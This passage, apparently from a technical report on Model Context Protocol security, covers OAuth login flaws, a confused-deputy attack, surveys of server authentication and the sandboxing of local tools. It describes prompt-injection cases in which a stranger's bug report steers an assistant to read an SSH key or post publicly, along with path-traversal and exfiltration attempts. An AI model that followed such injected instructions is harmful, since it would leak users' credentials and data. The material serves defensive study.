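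This proof has a gap for programs on the user's own machine. The file may list a return address on `localhost`, but it can't show which program is listening there. Malicious software on the developer's laptop could begin a login with the genuine assistant's ID, wait at a `localhost` address and receive the code. PKCE would not stop it, because the program that begins the login knows the verifier. The developer would see her real assistant's name on the consent page. MCP requires the page to display the return address's host name clearly, and recommends an extra warning when the client lists only `localhost` addresses. Her file converter could attempt this attack if it ran unconfined, but a sandbox with no network access should block it.

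Some clients also hold credentials from one authorization server that they must not send to another. If the tracker's metadata changes to list a different authorization server, the client must register again or report an error. Otherwise, an attacker who changed the metadata could collect the client's secret.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access to something and that an attacker tricks into misusing it. In MCP the problem can affect proxies, servers that connect many assistants to somebody else's service. Suppose the developer uses a reporting company's proxy to reach her issue tracker. The tracker's authorization server knows the proxy by a single fixed ID, whichever assistant is behind it, and the proxy lets assistants register with it dynamically. The attack then runs as follows:

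1. The developer connects her own assistant and approves the proxy on the tracker's consent page. The tracker's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she has approved this ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving a return address on the attacker's site, and sends her a link that begins a login for this client.
3. She clicks the link, and the proxy sends her browser on to the tracker's authorization server. It recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
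4. The proxy believes that she has approved the new client. It issues an authorization code and sends it to the attacker's site.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the tracker through the proxy as if they were her.

Exact redirect matching doesn't help, because the attacker registered the return address. Neither does PKCE, because the attacker began the login. The developer consented once, for her own assistant, but the tracker's authorization server can't distinguish that client from the attacker's.

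The proxy can tell the clients apart, so the Model Context Protocol requires it to ask for consent itself. Before sending a browser to the tracker, the proxy must check whether the user has approved this client. If she hasn't, it must show a page with the client's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the code. The developer would then see the unfamiliar client and return address, which she wasn't shown before.

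The proxy uses a state value to check that the browser returning from the tracker belongs to a login that the user approved. It must set the cookie holding this value only after she clicks "approve". If it sets the cookie when the page first loads, an attacker can bypass the page, because the browser already has the value that the later check looks for.

Although dynamic registration is deprecated, the attack still works against proxies that support it and don't ask for consent for each client.

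### A state handle is not a login

Some tasks take several requests. For example, the tracker might let an assistant build a long bug report over several calls before submitting it. Because MCP has no sessions, the tracker gives the client a state handle, such as a draft number, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument in each later call.

Knowing a draft's number doesn't prove ownership. If the developer's draft is number 1042, another customer can guess that 1043 exists, log in with a valid token and request it. If the tracker checks only the number, it will return someone else's draft. Handles can also leak, particularly as they pass through the model's input with the rest of the conversation.

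MCP therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each draft under both the handle and the user's identity, which the server should take from the verified token and never from the arguments. The other customer's request for draft 1043 then fails, because no draft is stored under that number and that customer's identity. Long random handles that expire add a second layer of protection.

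### When a read token meets a write request

The developer first used her assistant to summarise issues, so its token has only the scope `issues:read`. When she asks it to comment on an issue, the client sends a `tools/call` request with this token. The token is valid, but the tracker refuses the call with status 403, "Forbidden". The refusal includes the error `insufficient_scope` and the missing permission, `issues:write`.

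The client can now begin step-up authorization, a second login that asks for more access. It requests both `issues:read` and `issues:write`, since asking only for `issues:write` could leave it with a token that can no longer read issues. The developer sees the requested access and decides whether to allow it. If she agrees, the client repeats the call with its new token. The client should retry only a few times, so that a permanent refusal doesn't lead to endless login pages.

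Asking for access only when it's needed follows the principle of least privilege. A thief who steals the first token can read issues but can't change them. The developer also has a more meaningful choice, because she can connect the request for write access to the comment she has just asked for. The guidance warns that users may abandon a login if the consent page lists too many permissions.

Step-up authorization works poorly if the server doesn't clearly report which scopes it requires. If the tracker's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope in the tracker's published list, which means full access if the tracker lists them all. If the tracker reveals missing scopes one at a time, the developer has to log in several times for a single comment. And because clients add new scopes to old ones, an assistant may gradually accumulate broad access that it needed only once.

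A scope is also only an upper limit on what the assistant can do. `issues:write` lets it comment on issues, but the tracker still has to check whether the developer has access to the specific project.

### OAuth tokens and API keys

The main alternative is a static API key, a secret string that the developer copies once from the tracker's website into her assistant's settings and that the assistant sends with every request. Keys often remain valid until someone cancels them, and many give broad access to the account. A key identifies the account but not the application using it. If she pastes the same key into three assistants and one of them leaks it, she has to replace it in all three.

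OAuth improves on this with tokens that can expire within an hour and be limited to one server and the permissions the developer approved. She can also usually disconnect one application without affecting the rest. MCP's optional enterprise-managed authorization can move the approval from her to her employer.

Keys work without a browser, which suits unattended overnight jobs, and they need much less code. The mcp-remote flaw was in login code that a client using a key would not have needed.

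OAuth's advantages also depend on how people set it up. A read-only key that expired after a week would have been much safer than Langflow's year-long superuser tokens. Short token lifetimes are harder to maintain for long-running agents, which may keep working for hours after the user has left. Tabata describes refresh tokens as an important tool for such work, but a stolen refresh token can be nearly as useful to an attacker as a stolen key. For clients that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop assistants, MCP therefore requires authorization servers to replace each refresh token when the client uses it.

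### What a valid token does not show

A token that the tracker accepts is good evidence that the tracker's authorization server issued it for use at the tracker, that the developer approved certain permissions, and that the token has not expired. It is weaker evidence of who sent the request, because anyone who steals a bearer token can use it.

Nothing the tracker receives shows why the model made the request. If the assistant obeys the stranger's bug report from the earlier example, its client sends a valid token with the right audience and the `issues:write` scope, just as it would for a comment the developer had asked for. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the access-control company Permit.io, argues that OAuth scopes cannot settle whether each individual action should go ahead, so a separate policy check is needed. Permit.io has a commercial interest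 in selling such checks, but the bug report example shows that this gap exists. A policy could, for instance, stop an assistant from posting publicly after it has read a private file.

A successful login also doesn't show whether the server is malicious. It shows the tracker that the developer has approved the client, but shows the client only that it has reached the right web address and authorization server. The malicious icon library could use OAuth correctly, with its own authorization server and properly bound tokens, and still keep a copy of everything the assistant sent it.

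## How sound is authentication on servers now in use?

MCP's login checks protect only the servers whose developers have built them in. The most detailed test of live logins so far is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, to find 28,715 addresses with traces of MCP. A script then sent each address the opening handshake that MCP used before July 2026, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

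Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key.

Some servers, such as those that report the weather or search public documentation, don't need a login because they are much like public websites. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers, without saying how many, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected query a company's customer database of more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake, the kind of oversight a safe default would catch.

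The percentages are based on network addresses, so a company that runs the same server at ten addresses is counted ten times. About a third of the 1,118 OAuth servers that the researchers examined more closely were duplicates. The script may also have missed some well-protected servers, because it kept only those that replied in MCP's message format. It would have excluded a server that refused the handshake with a bare error page, making the share of open servers look larger than it is.

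### Nine flaws on 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well OAuth servers carried out their checks. Each test needed a client ID, and asking every operator for one would have taken too long, so they kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client register itself. They removed 387 duplicates, 316 servers behind company access controls, and 257 that failed to connect or did not offer registration after all. They also excluded 32 that required no login and 7 that skipped the user's part of the login, which left 119 servers.

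The researchers connected to these servers with the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor and recorded the login traffic. They then altered individual values to see whether the server would reject the request, for instance by deleting the PKCE challenge, which ties a login to the client that began it. They used their own accounts, confirmed every flaw by hand, and found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers.

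| Flaw | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any return address when a stranger registers a client | 114 | 95.8% |
| Allows a login without PKCE, or with its weak "plain" mode | 81 | 68.1% |
| Does not show the user the return address | 72 | 60.5% |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody has registered | 12 | 10.1% |
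| Uses PKCE with the client but not when logging in to another service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Trusts a return address that an attacker can alter inside the state value | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepts the same authorization code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| Uses a missing or predictable state value | 3 | 2.5% |

These counts add up to 335, but the paper gives the total as 325. An error of ten would not change the overall finding.

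Two of the rarer flaws arise in a second login, which 81 of the 119 servers make to another service on the user's behalf. The server has to store the address where it will send the user afterwards. Seven servers put that address in the state value, which passes through the user's browser, and accepted whatever came back without checking it. An attacker could change the address and receive the authorization code. A server can prevent this by keeping the address in its own records and sending only a random reference to it.

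### A return address that a stranger chose

One case study shows the most common flaw in a server that lets coding assistants read a company's software error reports. An attacker could register a new client with the server, give a return address on the attacker's own site and receive a genuine client ID. The attacker would then send someone a link to the server's real login page. If that person approved access, the authorization code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for an access token.

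The servers did not limit which return addresses a stranger could register. Seven of the nine CVEs that resulted from the study concern this flaw. As in the confused deputy attack, neither exact matching of return addresses nor PKCE would have helped.

It is debatable whether the 114 operators made a mistake. Dynamic registration is meant to let unfamiliar clients sign up, and an assistant that runs on a website needs a return address on that site. Zhou and colleagues recommend a list of permitted addresses, but an operator who accepted only known addresses would nearly be registering clients in advance. The 95.8% therefore mostly measures a weakness of the registration method, which MCP deprecated in July 2026.

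With open registration, the last check is the user, who can refuse if the consent page shows an unfamiliar destination address. On 72 of the 119 servers, the page showed no address. Since 114 servers had the registration flaw, at least 67 had both problems. On those servers, a stranger could register any address and the consent page would not have revealed it. The newer client ID metadata documents also depend on this page, because an attacker can publish one on their own domain.

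The PKCE result is probably less serious than it looks. The researchers tested only whether a server would accept a login without a challenge, so the result doesn't show whether servers ignore challenges they receive. An assistant that follows the specification sends a hashed challenge whenever it can, so its users probably still have PKCE's protection. People whose assistant omits the challenge are at risk. A strict server would refuse that login, and the assistant's developer would soon notice the mistake.

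In another case study, an attacker could take over accounts on a document-editing service whose server accepted an altered return address and did not require PKCE. Zhou and colleagues present this as two flaws working together, but PKCE alone would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker wrote the login link and could have included their own challenge. Exact matching of the return address would have stopped it.

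### How far do the results reach?

The 119 servers make up about 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan. All of them support dynamic registration, compared with 46% of OAuth servers overall, so the rates in the table don't describe OAuth servers in general. A server that accepts only clients its operator has approved can't have the most common flaw. Leaving out the 316 servers behind company access controls probably also removed some of the better-run ones. The paper's discussion treats the 1,118 servers with dynamic registration as if they were all the OAuth servers.

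OAuth security is also poor outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 study of 100 OAuth providers, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Of the providers that supported PKCE, 43% allowed it to be weakened or removed. The corresponding figure for the 119 MCP servers is 68.1%, but the two samples are too different to show that MCP developers are more careless.

The search engines also miss servers on private networks, where companies keep much of their sensitive data. Those servers could be safer because outsiders can't reach them, or they could have weaker logins because their developers rely on the network to keep strangers out. The customer database was one of these internal servers that had ended up on the public internet.

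The study dates from May 2026, two months before the current specification. That specification tightened several of the checks these servers failed, but servers already running don't change until someone updates them.

### Why do other surveys give such different figures?

The often-repeated figure that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which the security company Astrix published on 15 October 2025. Astrix collected 5,205 server projects from GitHub and had a language model read each project's README, the file that describes the software and how to set it up. The model sorted the projects by the type of credential the README mentioned. About 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and 26.4% were classified as "unknown".

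Astrix did not test any logins. Its survey mainly covered the credentials a server needs for other services, such as a key to someone's GitHub account, so it provides little evidence of how servers check their own callers. Some of the projects are also local servers, which have little use for MCP's OAuth login. Even as a measure of those credentials, the 8.5% figure for OAuth is probably low, because the share rises to about 11.5% if the unknowns are left out. Astrix sells products for managing such credentials.

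*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 live servers lacked OAuth. The remaining 8.2% agrees with the earlier figure only by coincidence, because Padilla, an independent researcher, tested only servers that completed a handshake without credentials. This excluded any server that demanded a login straight away, as an OAuth server normally should.

The 91.8% of servers without OAuth include some that use static tokens or API keys. In one of the scans, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, let anyone call a tool without a credential. This is well below the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found, perhaps because Padilla also searched directories where people list servers for others to use, whereas internet scans turn up more forgotten demo servers.

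Totals depend just as heavily on method. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, four days after the company began looking for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The scanner was probably still finding existing servers, since their number can hardly have grown that much in eight days. Some of the services were also not real. Censys concluded that "prod-corp-mcp-server", which appeared to expose API keys on 18 machines, was most likely a decoy or a deliberate fake.

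These differences make it hard to tell whether practice is improving. In December 2025 the security company Bitsight reported about 1,000 exposed servers without authorization, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). The 3,233 found a few months later may reflect more servers, worse habits or a wider search. The set of running servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 41.6% were unreachable three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, but temporary test servers would produce the same pattern.

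### Listings and alerts are not servers and flaws

In September 2026 the security company OX Security published a survey of 15,465 MCP servers. The company explains in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) that these were entries in five public directories, with 5,095 different host names among them. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names three directories.

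The survey's main figures cover where servers run and who controls their addresses, so they can't be compared with the login figures. For example, 15.6% of the host names led to machines outside the United States. But the survey's finding on abandoned addresses does bear on authentication. About 2.3% of the host names no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. An MCP client recognises a remote server by its web address, so the buyer of an expired domain would receive requests from every assistant still set up to use the old server. The buyer could also offer those assistants a login that passed all their checks.

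A server can also change address while keeping its name. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, found 370 that had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Many of these moves were probably routine changes of hosting company, but a user who trusted the name would have no easy way to tell them from hostile ones.

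Some of the most alarming percentages come from automated security scanners. To test the scanners' reliability, Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different servers assembled from public code, and got more than 37,000 of them running for testing. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample checked by hand were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

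A percentage taken straight from a scanner is therefore a poor measure of how many servers have a real flaw. This doesn't mean that half the flagged servers are safe, because one server can set off many alerts. Zhou and colleagues' tool also raised false alerts, 54 out of 379, but the researchers removed them by hand before reporting their results.

### When a server can't tell its callers apart

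A server can log in to another service correctly and still fail to check who is using that login. Suppose the developer's company runs a server that posts messages to its team chat. The server logs in to the chat service when it starts and uses that login for every request. If it doesn't check its callers, anyone who can reach it can read and post messages as the company without stealing a password or token. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this caller identity confusion in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. Their examples include servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud service.

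Researchers analysed the code of 6,137 server projects to measure how common insecure authentication is. Their software traced each tool from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command, and looked for a check on the caller. When it found a check whose effect was unclear, it ran the server and called the tool. By this test, 2,846 projects (46.4%) were insecure.

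In the paper's breakdown by category, 1,279 projects had no check, and 242 checked once and reused the result for later calls. The largest group, with 1,639 projects, checked at runtime but did so incompletely or inconsistently. Some projects fall into more than one group. Popular projects were secure less often, at 34.8% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, compared with 48.1% of those with the fewest stars.

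The 46.4% figure may slightly understate the share of projects with insecure code. Huang and colleagues list only 2,554 projects as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Among the projects they did classify, nearly 53% are insecure.

The 46.4% figure is probably much too high as a measure of danger, though. The attack requires a server that an outsider can reach over a network, and source code doesn't show where people run the server. A local server that communicates over stdio has only one caller, so it can't mistake one caller for another. In a smaller check of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found 8 (about 9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That share may be a better guide to serious exposure.

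MCP's current authorization rules require a server to check the caller's token on every request, which should make it harder to reuse one caller's login for another by accident. But a developer could still write a server that checks each token properly and then carries out every request through one powerful shared account, giving all callers the same access.

### Are logins mostly missing or mostly faulty?

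Researchers have found far more live servers with no login than with a faulty one, but they have also searched much harder for missing logins. A scanner can detect an open server within seconds, whereas to test for flaws, Zhou and colleagues needed an account, a complete login and a person to judge the result. All 119 servers they tested this way had confirmed flaws, so the true number of flawed servers is certain to be higher. The code analysis required none of these steps, and it found more projects with a weak check than with no check.

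Faulty logins probably put more valuable data at risk than missing ones do. Most of the open servers in the random selection held nothing sensitive, whereas people generally set up OAuth because a server gives access to somebody's account. The customer database is an exception and shows how bad a missing login can be. Static tokens and keys, which protect 29% of live servers, have had the least scrutiny. Padilla reports that many of the static tokens in the vulnerabilities he documented were predictable or empty, and an empty token gives hardly more protection than no login.

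A default can supply a missing login without any effort from the server's developer. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts them behind a shared gateway that requires an access token. According to *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), none of the servers hosted there allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. The 35% appears to be based on only about twenty servers, seven of them open, and the whole Smithery result comes from a single gateway.

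Requiring a login would not have helped the 119 servers, which already had one. Their operators needed safer settings in the login software, such as refusing any request without a hashed PKCE challenge and always showing the return address on the consent page. A shared gateway could apply such settings to thousands of servers at once, but a flaw in the gateway would expose all of them.

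## How does a sandbox confine a tool, and how well does it work?

A login controls who may call a server, but it doesn't change what a local server can do on the user's machine. When the developer's assistant starts the file converter, the operating system treats the converter as one of her own programs. It can open her documents and connect to any address her laptop can reach. It may also inherit the assistant's environment variables. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that developers often keep API keys in these variables and leave other credentials in folders such as `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh` (`~` is the home folder).

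Approving a call doesn't narrow this access. The host can show the developer the tool's name and arguments, but after she approves, the server's own code determines which files it opens. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting weakness "filesystem capability laundering", in which an attacker uses arguments to make a tool with an innocent description read files unrelated to its purpose.

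Their main example is a server that Anthropic published for Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Its `git_add` tool takes a list of files to include in the next saved version, and it didn't check that those files were inside the project. An attacker who influenced the list could add a private key from elsewhere on the disk. The server would then return the key the next time the assistant requested the pending changes. Release 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-27735. Checking who had published the server would not have helped, because the server was not malicious.

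### Files, network, system calls and resources

A sandbox replaces the user's broad access with a short list of what the program needs. The list has four parts.

The file rules list the folders the program may read and, separately, the folders it may change. The program may not access anything else on the disk.

The network rules list the destinations a tool may contact, and many tools need none. If a tool does need a few sites, the sandbox can force its connections through a proxy that checks each host name against the list. Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime works this way, but Anthropic warns that it relies on the host name the confined program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Malicious code may therefore reach an unlisted site that shares infrastructure with a listed one. Long lists are also risky because they may include sites like github.com, where an attacker can open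 an account and have stolen data sent to it.

System calls are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things such as open a file, start another program or use the network. A converter needs only some of the calls that Linux offers. A filter called seccomp can block the rest, which gives malicious code fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

Resource limits cap memory, processor time and the number of processes, so that a faulty tool can't freeze the machine. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that enforces its memory limit by adding up the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code, but recommend the kernel's own accounting, known as cgroups, against code that is trying to exhaust the machine's resources.

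The file and network rules depend on each other. If the converter has no network access but can write anywhere, it can add a command to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, and that command will run outside the sandbox with full network access. If the converter can read anywhere, it can leak keys without writing to any file, because a local server can always send data in its replies to the client. The Git server leaked keys this way. The assistant might then copy a leaked key into a comment on the public issue tracker.

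A sandbox that limits access to files but not the network also leaves theft possible. The converter could send an outsider every document it is allowed to read, and those may be the documents the developer most wants to protect. It could also probe other machines on her company's network.

### A policy for the file converter

The converter's whole policy can fit in a few lines:

```
read         ~/projects/design/
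write        ~/projects/design/pdf/
write        /tmp/converter/
read         the converter's own program and libraries
network      none
environment  PATH, TMPDIR
limits       4 processes, 1 GB of memory
otherwise    deny
```

When Wang and Zheng ran common development tools in their sandbox, the main adjustment was to give each tool access to its temporary folders, which are easy to forget.

The developer asks for a PDF of her design document, and the model calls the converter with the path `~/projects/design/spec.md`. The kernel lets the converter open the file because it is in a readable folder, and the converter saves the PDF in the output folder.

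**Reading an SSH key.** The stranger's bug report now leads the model to call the converter with `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a common location for the private key that a developer uses to log in to other machines. The call is valid, and an unconfined converter would carry it out. In the sandbox, no rule covers the file, so the kernel denies access. The converter returns an error, and the key never enters the conversation.

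The attacker could try to disguise the path as `~/projects/design/../../.ssh/id_ed25519`, where each `..` means "go up one folder". This fails too, because the kernel checks the file the path leads to, not the text of the path. Servers that check paths themselves often get this wrong. MCP's reference server for file access once compared only the beginning of the path, so permission for a folder named `design` would also have covered one named `design-private`. In an automated scan of server code, Huang and colleagues found more suspected faulty path checks (61.6% of 10,304 findings) than suspected missing ones (36.4%).

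**Contacting an unknown address.** Finally, suppose a malicious update makes the converter try to send the design document to `203.0.113.7`. The policy allows no network access, so the connection fails before any data leaves. If the converter had to download fonts from one site, the policy would allow only that site, and connections to any other address would still fail.

The separate output folder matters because a converter that could write to the whole project could change the scripts that Git runs automatically, or a `.mcp.json` file, which can list the commands that start local servers. Those commands often run outside any sandbox. NVIDIA therefore treats blocking writes to such configuration files as mandatory, even inside the project. Anthropic's runtime blocks writes to several of them by default. On Linux, however, it lists the files to block only at startup, according to Anthropic's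 *Choose a sandbox environment*, so it doesn't cover a Git project created later in the session.

### Which kind of isolation?

Very different technologies can enforce the same policy. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies: in a kernel that the sandbox shares with the rest of the machine, in a programming language's runtime, or between two separate kernels.

| Means | What separates the tool from the machine | Approximate start-up time | Main drawback |
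|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules: Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp on Linux | The machine's own kernel checks the process against a policy | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | A kernel flaw can let code escape |
| Containers, such as Docker | The same kernel gives the process its own view of files and network | 300 ms | A kernel flaw can let code escape; someone must maintain container images |
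| User-space kernel: gVisor | A substitute kernel handles most system calls | 200 ms | Slower file access; some programs don't work |
| MicroVM: Firecracker | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | 100 ms | Needs hardware support for virtual machines |
| WebAssembly | A language runtime that offers only chosen functions | No comparable figure | Developers must build the tool for it |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other figures are rough guides. Anthropic gives a similar start-up time for Firecracker, under 125 ms, with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

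Operating-system rules and containers are weakest against attacks on the kernel, because the confined code shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. With gVisor, an attacker would first have to break the substitute kernel. With a microVM, the attacker would have to take over the inner kernel and then escape from the software that runs the virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for coding agents because of the shared-kernel risk, since these agents constantly run newly written code. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives each agent job its own Firecracker microVM, describes this as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough.

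The ranking does not always hold. Anthropic notes that a virtual machine is only as secure as the software that runs it, and may be no more secure than gVisor. Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, accepts that microVMs are stronger than containers but says that how they compare with Seatbelt depends on the attacks one expects.

Operating-system rules are probably enough to start with on the developer's laptop. They stop the easy attack, in which a tool opens the key file, and force an attacker to find a flaw in the kernel instead. A company that runs code from many strangers on one machine has more to lose from such a flaw. Wang and Zheng, who don't claim that Sandlock protects against kernel flaws, recommend microVMs in that situation.

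WebAssembly offers very precise control over what a tool can access. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) presents a scanner for examining MCP servers before adoption. It uses WebAssembly to give a server access to selected environment variables and one data folder, and it denies or supervises network access by default. Many existing servers can't run in WebAssembly, however. The scanner can run them as ordinary programs, and the paper advises adding Docker or bubblewrap in that case.

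Sandboxes mostly add little delay compared with the time a model takes to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor slows sequential file reads by 20 to 40% and adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a model's response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng found that Redis, a very fast database, handled as many requests in Sandlock as with no sandbox, but only about 76% as many in Docker. Few MCP tools run under a heavy enough load for that difference to matter.

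A sandbox can also fail to start, for example because a required package is missing. Sandlock will not run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code continues unsandboxed by default if its sandbox can't start, but a setting makes it stop instead. Researchers have also found flaws in sandboxes, which developers patched, so Model Context Protocol's advice is to keep sandboxes up to date.

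### One sandbox around the agent, or one for each tool?

An agent's sandbox may not cover its MCP servers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands that the agent runs, so local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. NVIDIA reports that many agent products have the same gap because their designers sandboxed the command line but not other features.

A user can close the gap by running the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, so that the servers it starts run inside too. The user then has only one policy to write, and the sandbox protects the rest of the machine from everything in the session.

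The drawback is that this policy must allow everything that any program in the sandbox needs. The developer's assistant must reach its model provider and the issue tracker, and change files across her project. A converter in the same sandbox gets all of that access. It could read a password stored elsewhere in the project and send it to any site on the shared list. This breaks the principle of least privilege, although the potential damage is much smaller than with no sandbox.

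Giving each server its own sandbox solves this problem. With Anthropic's runtime, the user puts `srt` in front of the command that starts the server. The user can then block the converter's network access without blocking the assistant's, but somebody has to write a policy for every server.

A sandbox for each call can be even tighter. Wang and Zheng suggest that a long-running server start a new confined process every time the assistant uses a tool. The policy for one file conversion could then name a single input file and a single output file. Start-up time matters more in this design because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At that rate, 300 ms per command adds a noticeable delay, while 6 ms does not. The design also relies on the server to confine its own work, so it protects against hostile arguments and faulty libraries, but a malicious server could skip the sandbox.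 To prevent that, the host would have to apply the sandbox from outside.

A dangerous task can also be split across separate sandboxes. One process could read private files without network access, while another could use the network but not open those files. Wang and Zheng point out that this controls what each process can reach, not what the first passes to the second. Huang and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which one tool writes attacker-controlled text to a file that another tool later reads. Each tool stays within its own limits, and Huang and colleagues don't test for such combinations.

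The two approaches can work together, with an outer boundary around the agent and a narrower one around each server. But nesting sandboxes can be difficult. For example, Anthropic's Linux sandbox needs a special mode to run inside an ordinary Docker container, and Anthropic warns that this mode "considerably weakens security" unless something else provides the isolation.

### How can a tool use a key without holding it?

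Some local servers need a credential to work. Suppose the developer replaces the remote issue-tracker server with a local one that calls the tracker's API using her key. Under MCP, a local server should take its credentials from the environment, so the host puts the key in an environment variable for the server to read. A file rule that hides `~/.ssh` doesn't protect this key, because the host has already given it to the server.

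The simplest improvement is to start each server with an almost empty environment and add only what it needs. The tracker server gets the tracker key and the converter gets no key, so a malicious converter has no credentials in its environment to steal. NVIDIA also recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived tokens that a separate program issues on demand.

A stronger method keeps the key outside the sandbox. The tracker server sends its request without the key, and a proxy on the host adds it before forwarding the request to the tracker. The server can use the account but can't copy the key. The proxy can also record requests and refuse those addressed to other sites.

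Encryption makes this harder to set up. Most services accept only encrypted connections, and a proxy can't add anything to a request that it can't read. If the server allows it, the user can set it to contact the proxy directly. Otherwise, the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, and the sandbox must be set to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, which many MCP servers run on. Its standard `fetch()` function ignores proxy settings unless the user changes a setting. The sandbox's network rules stop such a server from bypassing the proxy, so it can't reach the tracker at all.

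Another option is to split the server in two. Anthropic describes a Git server that accepts commands inside the sandbox and passes them to a program on the host, which adds the credentials and contacts the remote service. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine similarly holds the user's GitHub token, and the session receives only a limited credential. *Tracekit Box* also keeps an agent's credentials outside the microVM, which can reach the host only through channels the host provides.

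Keeping the key outside the sandbox limits theft more than misuse. While running, a malicious tracker server could still delete issues through the proxy unless the proxy checked what each request did. The postmark-mcp package, which added a hidden recipient to every email, could still have added the recipient through a proxy that allowed all email requests, but its users would not have had to replace their Postmark keys.

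### AgentBound: permissions modelled on Android

Someone has to write a policy for each server, and most users don't know what a server needs. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a system first released in 2025, adapts the Android permission model, in which each app comes with a list of the permissions it may request. A file called the AgentManifest lists a server's permissions, and a sandbox called AgentBox enforces them.

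A manifest describes the server in a sentence or two and lists the permissions it needs from a fixed set of 17. The converter's manifest would contain `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`, but not `mcp.ac.network.client`. These permissions are general, so the user makes them specific when the server starts, for example by choosing the folder it may read. If the agent tries to grant a permission that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBox stops the server.

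AgentBox runs each server unchanged in a Docker container that starts with no privileges. It gives the container access to the approved folders and environment variables, and sets the firewall to allow only the approved sites. The firewall filters by IP address, so it would also allow any other site at an approved address. AgentBox also downloads and installs the server's package before it closes the network. Packages can run their own code during installation, so a malicious one might send out whatever the container already held.

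### How accurate are the generated manifests?

A language model can write the manifest. Bühler and colleagues tested this on 296 of the most popular MCP servers. A smaller model (GPT-5 mini) read each server's code and documentation five times, each time drafting a manifest with a reason for every permission. A larger model (GPT-5) then compared the drafts with the code and wrote the final version. The researchers repeated the process with Android's list of permissions to check whether their own permission vocabulary had left anything out. The two runs together cost $99.25.

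The often-quoted accuracy of 80.9% represents 17 of 21 verdicts from developers. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never answered. Seventeen accepted the manifest as correct, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and were not counted. The paper claims the manifests were complete because no developer reported a missing permission. Some did complain of unnecessary permissions, including one who pointed out that the server never read local files, although its manifest included permission to do so.

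The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%). Most of the 17 permissions, such as access to the camera or Bluetooth, are easy to rule out for most servers, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched exactly. In 23 of the 29 errors, the generator had left out a permission. Omissions are the safer kind of error because, like fail-safe defaults, they deny access rather than grant it.

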